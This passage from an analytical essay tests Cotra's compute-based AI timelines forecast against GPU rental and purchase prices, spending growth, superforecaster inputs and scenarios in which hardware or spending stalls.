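Cotra also used rental prices, so they allow a direct check of her forecast. At a third of peak speed, as she assumed, an H100 at $2.74 an hour provides 4.3 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit FLOP per dollar and a B200 at $9.52 provides 2.8 × 10¹⁷. Her forecast for late 2026 works out at a little over 6 × 10¹⁷, so at 16 bits hardware is behind schedule. Counting 8-bit operations instead, as her forecast allows, doubles both figures, which puts the H100 above the forecast and the B200 below it.

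The increase seems to come from a shortage rather than a technical limit. Nvidia's gross margin was slightly higher than a year earlier, which would be odd if rising production costs were the main problem. Components are probably also getting more expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe a memory chip shortage that is raising memory prices. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the next quarter. A shortage can still push back the dates in a forecast that depends on the cost of computing, but building more factories can end the shortage.

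### The claim that progress peaked in 2018

Dettmers argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and that later gains came from one-off features. Taken literally, the first claim is false. In Epoch AI's data, the GB200, the first Blackwell chip to sell in large numbers, delivers 2.8 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 of 2020, and none of that gain comes from lower precision. Even at the high rental prices of November 2026, a B200 does nearly twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as the V100 did at the $1 an hour that Cotra assumed in 2020.

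The second half is more defensible. AI Impacts found that the lowest launch price for 32-bit arithmetic had not fallen between 2017 and early 2020, and memory bandwidth per dollar has grown slowly throughout. Most of the rapid progress since 2018 came from tensor cores and shorter numbers. But AI developers use those features, so a measure of what a training budget bought should include them. They also matter for predicting how long the improvement can last.

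### A failed bet and a prediction

Shortly before the H100 came out, Jacob Cannell, who made the pessimistic estimate of chips' energy limits, argued online that Moore's law was reaching its natural end. Oliver Habryka, another writer on AI, offered him a bet of $1,000 at even odds that FLOP per dollar would double at least every three years for the next six years. Cannell was interested, but first wanted to define a FLOP, choose the eligible GPUs and agree on how to calculate the price, preferably from a standard rental rate, and they never settled the terms. Cannell also said his claim was about transistor density, and that he expected some further progress in FLOP per dollar even after Moore's law ended.

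Cannell later thought that he should have accepted a narrow version of the bet, because the H100's price had risen about as much as its speed. Habryka needed a fourfold improvement in six years, and people who agree about the chips could still disagree about who will win, depending on which prices they use. By Epoch AI's purchase prices, Habryka would be close to winning already, since the GB300 delivers 3.7 times as much performance per dollar as the A100. By 16-bit rental prices, he would be at risk of losing, because the B200 currently delivers less performance per dollar than the H100.

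In late 2021, Cannell also gave a 65% chance that standard chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. Nvidia rates the A100, the flagship at the time, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 400 watts. The B300, from 2025, performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit or 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and uses 1,100 watts.

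| Comparison | A100, trillion operations per joule | B300, trillion operations per joule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 0.78 | 2.0 | 2.6-fold |
| 4-bit on both | 3.1 | 12.7 | 4.1-fold |
| 16-bit on the A100, 4-bit on the B300 | 0.78 | 12.7 | 16-fold |

If lower precision counts, the tenfold gain arrived three years early. At constant precision, it will probably not arrive by 2028, because the rate since 2020 would produce only about a fivefold gain by then. Cannell broke the gain down into a factor of 2 from manufacturing and a factor of 5 from better low-precision circuits, so he seems to have meant lower precision to count, at least partly. A hundredfold gain looks out of reach on all three comparisons.

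The 16-bit result also shows that long trends can mislead. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's top GPUs grew by 55% a year from 2007 to 2025. At that rate, efficiency would have risen ninefold between the A100 and the B300, but it rose only 2.6-fold because the gain from introducing tensor cores came before the A100.

### How much of the growth came from money

According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Spending rose about 16-fold and the average chip's performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power bought each quarter rose 40-fold.

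Because the two factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit:

spending's share = log(16) ÷ (log(16) + log(2.5)) ≈ 75%

Better hardware price-performance accounted for the other quarter. Cotra had expected it to contribute more. Her doubling times implied that it would account for 44% of the growth in the compute developers could buy, excluding algorithmic progress.

If price-performance had stopped improving at the start of 2023, quarterly compute purchases would have grown 16-fold by the end of 2025 instead of 40-fold. At the rate spending was growing, buyers would have made up the difference in about eleven months. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the end of Moore's law to stop AI progress soon, but only if spending keeps growing extraordinarily fast.

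The calculation has two weaknesses. It covers all AI chips, including those used to answer users' requests, but Cotra's model concerns the budget of the largest single training run. It also treats spending and hardware progress as independent, though each affects the other. Chip makers can afford ambitious designs because their customers spend so much, and customers might have spent less if Blackwell had been no better than its predecessor.

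Spending has kept growing since then. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to July 2026 and $107.6 billion for the quarter to October, 110% more than a year earlier. These figures include networking equipment, so they aren't exactly comparable with Epoch AI's series. But even if price-performance improved by 49% over the same year, which the rise in rents makes doubtful, spending accounted for about two thirds of the growth in computing power bought. According to secwatch.observer, NVIDIA forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, and its commitments to buy supplies had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion.

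## What slower hardware does to the forecast dates

A forecaster can test the objection by rerunning Cotra's model with slower hardware progress and seeing how far the dates move. Nostalgebraist, the blogger who thought the model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law continues, compared the model's results for several amounts of hardware progress.

### Re-runs of Cotra's model

| Total gain in FLOP per dollar after 2020 | Probability that the computation is affordable by 2100 |
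|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 860-fold (six times the gain on Cotra's itemised list) | 52% |
| About 86,000-fold | 66% |
| About 9 million-fold (Cotra's forecast) | 78% |

Hardware progress accounts for more than half of the 78% probability forecast for 2100, so nostalgebraist was right that this forecast depends heavily on it. But even if chips had never improved after 2020, the probability would still be one in three, because budgets would keep growing and algorithms would keep getting better. Each tenfold gain in hardware adds six or seven percentage points. Ho and colleagues' energy limit, at 2023 electricity prices, is about a hundred times below Cotra's ceiling, so accepting it would lower the probability from 78% to about 66%.

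Cotra expected hardware to be about 4,000 times better in 2050 than in 2020. At six percentage points for each factor of ten, removing all of that gain would lower her 46% probability for 2050 by roughly 20 points.

Cotra also ran a deliberately cautious version, which assumed that compute prices would halve every 3.5 years and stop falling after a total drop of about four orders of magnitude. She chose cautious values for other inputs as well, and the median forecast was about 2100.

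Hadshar explains that staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required but replaced her other inputs. The new inputs were forecasts from about 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
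| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the computation required, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The estimate of FLOP per dollar used here comes from Cotra's 2022 update, which raised her original figure almost tenfold. She had learned that the A100 was two to three times better than her reference chip, that big companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and that developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third.

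With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The probability that the computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, with a range of 7% to 32%.

Most of that delay comes from assumptions other than hardware progress, and Hadshar names spending growth as the largest cause. If prices halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5, a dollar buys about 15 times less computation in 2050. But spending that starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million by then, whereas Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP allows around $500 billion. Many superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what a rich company could raise.

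Some of the inputs were already wrong by 2023. A dollar bought more computation than either Cotra or the superforecasters had expected, and the actual figure fell outside the superforecasters' 90% range. The largest training run had already cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters predicted. Cotra's $1 billion was more than ten times the actual cost in 2023, though her forecast was for 2025. According to Hadshar, some superforecasters had relied on old price data and so predicted future prices above the current ones. The organisers had also asked them about the retail price of a widely used processor, which leaves out much of the progress in AI chips.

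The superforecasters' long-run spending forecast now looks even worse. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That sum pays for much more than one training run, but it is over thirty times what their forecast implies the largest run of 2050 will cost.

These inputs also don't explain the superforecasters' scepticism. Cotra's model with their numbers gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The question used a demanding definition, a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Even so, most of them evidently rejected the model itself, so no correction to its hardware inputs would have changed their minds much.

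### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

By 2026, John Crox had compared measured trends with the forecasts in Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's work to include AI speeding up AI research. Astral Codex Ten applies Crox's comparison to Cotra's forecasts as well. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical computation grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms made each operation 3.0 times as effective.

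The number 3.6 appears twice, which may be a coincidence or a slip. If the forecast was 3.6, and Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, as Astral Codex Ten reports, they must have expected physical computation to grow about 2.8-fold a year. They would then have underestimated annual algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.3 and annual growth in physical computation by a factor of only 1.3. If the forecast was lower, they underestimated growth by more, and Davidson's original settings implied growth of only about 2.5-fold.

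Cotra got spending and prices roughly right. She didn't account for companies running their chips for longer on each model, but her main mistake was about algorithms. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test. By comparison, a threefold annual gain halves the computation needed in under eight months.

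Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model predicts AI able to automate the whole economy by about 2030, ten years earlier than the original. Astral Codex Ten attributes the earlier date to the measured growth rates, but those rates alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's lower estimate of the computation required, 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. He based that estimate on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

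Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also answers nostalgebraist. He calls continued hardware progress one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. This is too kind to Cotra, because a meteor was never likely, while chip progress had already slowed by 2020. He is more convincing when he agrees with nostalgebraist that an elaborate model can depend on one or two guesses. Nostalgebraist had mentioned in passing that Cotra's algorithm forecast deserved little trust. That forecast turned out to be the guess that mattered most, and correcting it makes the dates earlier.

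### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much a hardware freeze matters at present growth rates. Suppose that from the start of 2027 spending on the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year, price-performance 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 10.5-fold a year, or 1.02 orders of magnitude. If one or more of these stops growing in 2030, the arrival date is

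date = 2030 + (orders of magnitude left in 2030) ÷ log₁₀(product of the remaining yearly growth factors)

The table shows results for targets six and twelve orders of magnitude away. In the last row, algorithms also improve at half their former pace, so their efficiency grows 1.7-fold a year.

| What happens in 2030 | Six orders to go | Twelve orders to go |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2032.9 | 2038.8 |
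| Price-performance freezes | 2033.4 | 2040.2 |
| Spending freezes | 2034.7 | 2044.3 |
| Both freeze | 2036.2 | 2048.7 |
| Both freeze and algorithmic progress halves | 2042.3 | 2067.5 |

If spending keeps growing, a total freeze in price-performance delays the nearer target by about six months and the farther one by about a year and a half. Once spending has stopped growing, the same freeze delays each target three times as long.

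The 2038.8 date is not realistic. Spending would have to grow about 47,000-fold to reach it, so a training run that cost $1 billion in 2027 would cost $47 trillion. For a target that far away, spending must level off, after which chip prices matter a great deal. The nearer target requires about a 220-fold increase, which is enormous but not impossible.

The last row matters most, because algorithmic progress may well depend on computation. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some ideas only work at a large scale. Carl Shulman, who has written about AI forecasting, cites tests of old and new chess programs as part of the evidence. The winners of the 1995 computer chess championship could have won with about 50 times less computation if they had had modern software, and could have spent well over 1,000 times less if they had had modern hardware. But no realistic amount of hardware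 would have brought the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015, because programmers had since found new methods that could make use of faster machines.

On the other hand, developers who can't buy better chips have more reason to look for better algorithms. That would soften the slowdown, but they would still have less computation for experiments than if chips had kept improving. The halved pace in the table is an assumption, since nobody has observed frontier AI research during a long freeze in computing.

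### If spending stalls as well

Shulman makes a version of the objection that these results don't refute. Rapid growth in spending increases the compute developers use by many orders of magnitude in a few years, so the chance of reaching advanced AI is concentrated in those years. If developers don't succeed by then and chips have stopped improving, the chance is lower in every later year.

Suppose each order of magnitude of effective compute has a 5% chance of being enough for transformative AI, which is roughly how Cotra's model spreads its probability. At the worked example's full growth rate, the chance is about 5% a year. It falls to 3% if spending stops growing, 2.4% if hardware price-performance also stops improving, and 1.2% if the rate of algorithmic progress halves as well. So if hardware stopped getting cheaper, the odds for the next few years would hardly change, but the forecast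 date could be decades later if those years passed without success.

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that growth in training compute might slow after 2028. He expects the largest training systems that year to cost about $140 billion and to be able to train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Companies can't keep increasing their spending at the same rate beyond about 2029, he argues, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. The supply of natural text to train on will also run out around then. With flat budgets, another 2,000-fold increase in training compute would take about 22 years.

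Two changes would shorten the wait. Chip makers might have to give up their profits, which Nesov estimates would cut a system's cost by at most 60% and save up to 2.8 years. Budgets would probably also keep growing slowly. If the largest system cost $840 billion by 2050, developers would complete the 2,000-fold increase around 2045.

The wait could also be much longer, because price-performance itself depends on spending. Chip makers have kept improving transistors by spending more and more on research and factories. The cost of a leading factory has doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. TSMC's Fab 18, which began production in 2020, cost $17 billion. At that rate, by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the whole world produces in a year. With a lower estimate of 13% growth a year, this would happen around 2110.

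The world economy takes roughly 25 years to double, six times as long as the cost of a chip factory takes to double. If chip makers had to hold their spending to a fixed share of the economy, and progress depended only on that spending, the doubling time for price-performance would stretch from 3.5 years to about 20. The link between spending and progress is probably looser, because new factories also produce more and phone makers help pay for research. Nesov adds that chip research takes years to reach products, so spending in the 2020s could still improve chips in the 2030s. But a forecaster who assumes that budgets stop growing while hardware keeps improving 1.4-fold a year is being optimistic.

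Construction times could slow the growth of spending even if investors remain willing to fund it. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent a small number of GPUs almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years. Once a company invests around $300 billion in computing, it may need new cutting-edge chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors will want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so spending will grow more slowly as building times lengthen.

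Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to this lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and if that kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030. Epoch AI calculates that longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. A delay is plausible, but its size is doubtful. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would give a delay of about two years. Epoch AI gets about five years by letting the delays accumulate. Later in the same article, it uses eight months for each tenfold increase as its main estimate and treats four as plausible.

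The delay also applies to a company's total stock of computing. A developer can still enlarge its biggest training run for another year or two by giving it a greater share of the chips. Some projects also finish much faster than usual, such as xAI's Colossus data centre, which was built in 122 days.

Spending on compute does not appear to be slowing so far. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic's had risen from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Fourfold growth can't last, regardless of progress in transistors, because it would bring Anthropic's spending to a trillion dollars a year by the end of 2028.

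### How to build hardware limits into a forecast

A forecaster should project price-performance for the chips that AI developers buy, not transistor density, and set a separate ceiling for each source of improvement. Lower precision and thinner profit margins can give only limited gains, while better transistors and chip designs can keep contributing slowly for longer. Cotra used one doubling time and one distant ceiling for all improvement after 2025, so a one-time gain could support a fifty-year trend.

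The date and depth of a slowdown are uncertain, so the model should draw them from probability distributions. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the GPU forecast that put the limits at around 2030 and 2033, criticised Cotra for using single values for price halving times and algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten points out that her model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast. Distributions would have widened the range in both directions and might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms.

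In the six-order example, the target date depends heavily on when growth stops. If spending and price-performance both stop growing in 2028, the target date is 2038.4. If they stop in 2032, it is 2033.9, and stopping in 2033 or later does not delay it. The same method works for partial slowdowns, such as price-performance growing 1.2-fold a year instead of stopping.

The model should also link hardware progress and spending. Suppose a forecaster gives each a 50% chance of freezing in 2030. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that both freeze and the target slips to 2036.2. If they always freeze together, the chance is 50%. The actual chance is probably somewhere in between. The model should also let algorithmic progress respond to the amount of computation.

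Every forecast should include a run with price-performance frozen at its current level, so that readers can see how much the forecast date depends on further improvement. In the six-order example, freezing it at the start of 2027 delays the date by one year, from 2032.9 to 2033.9.
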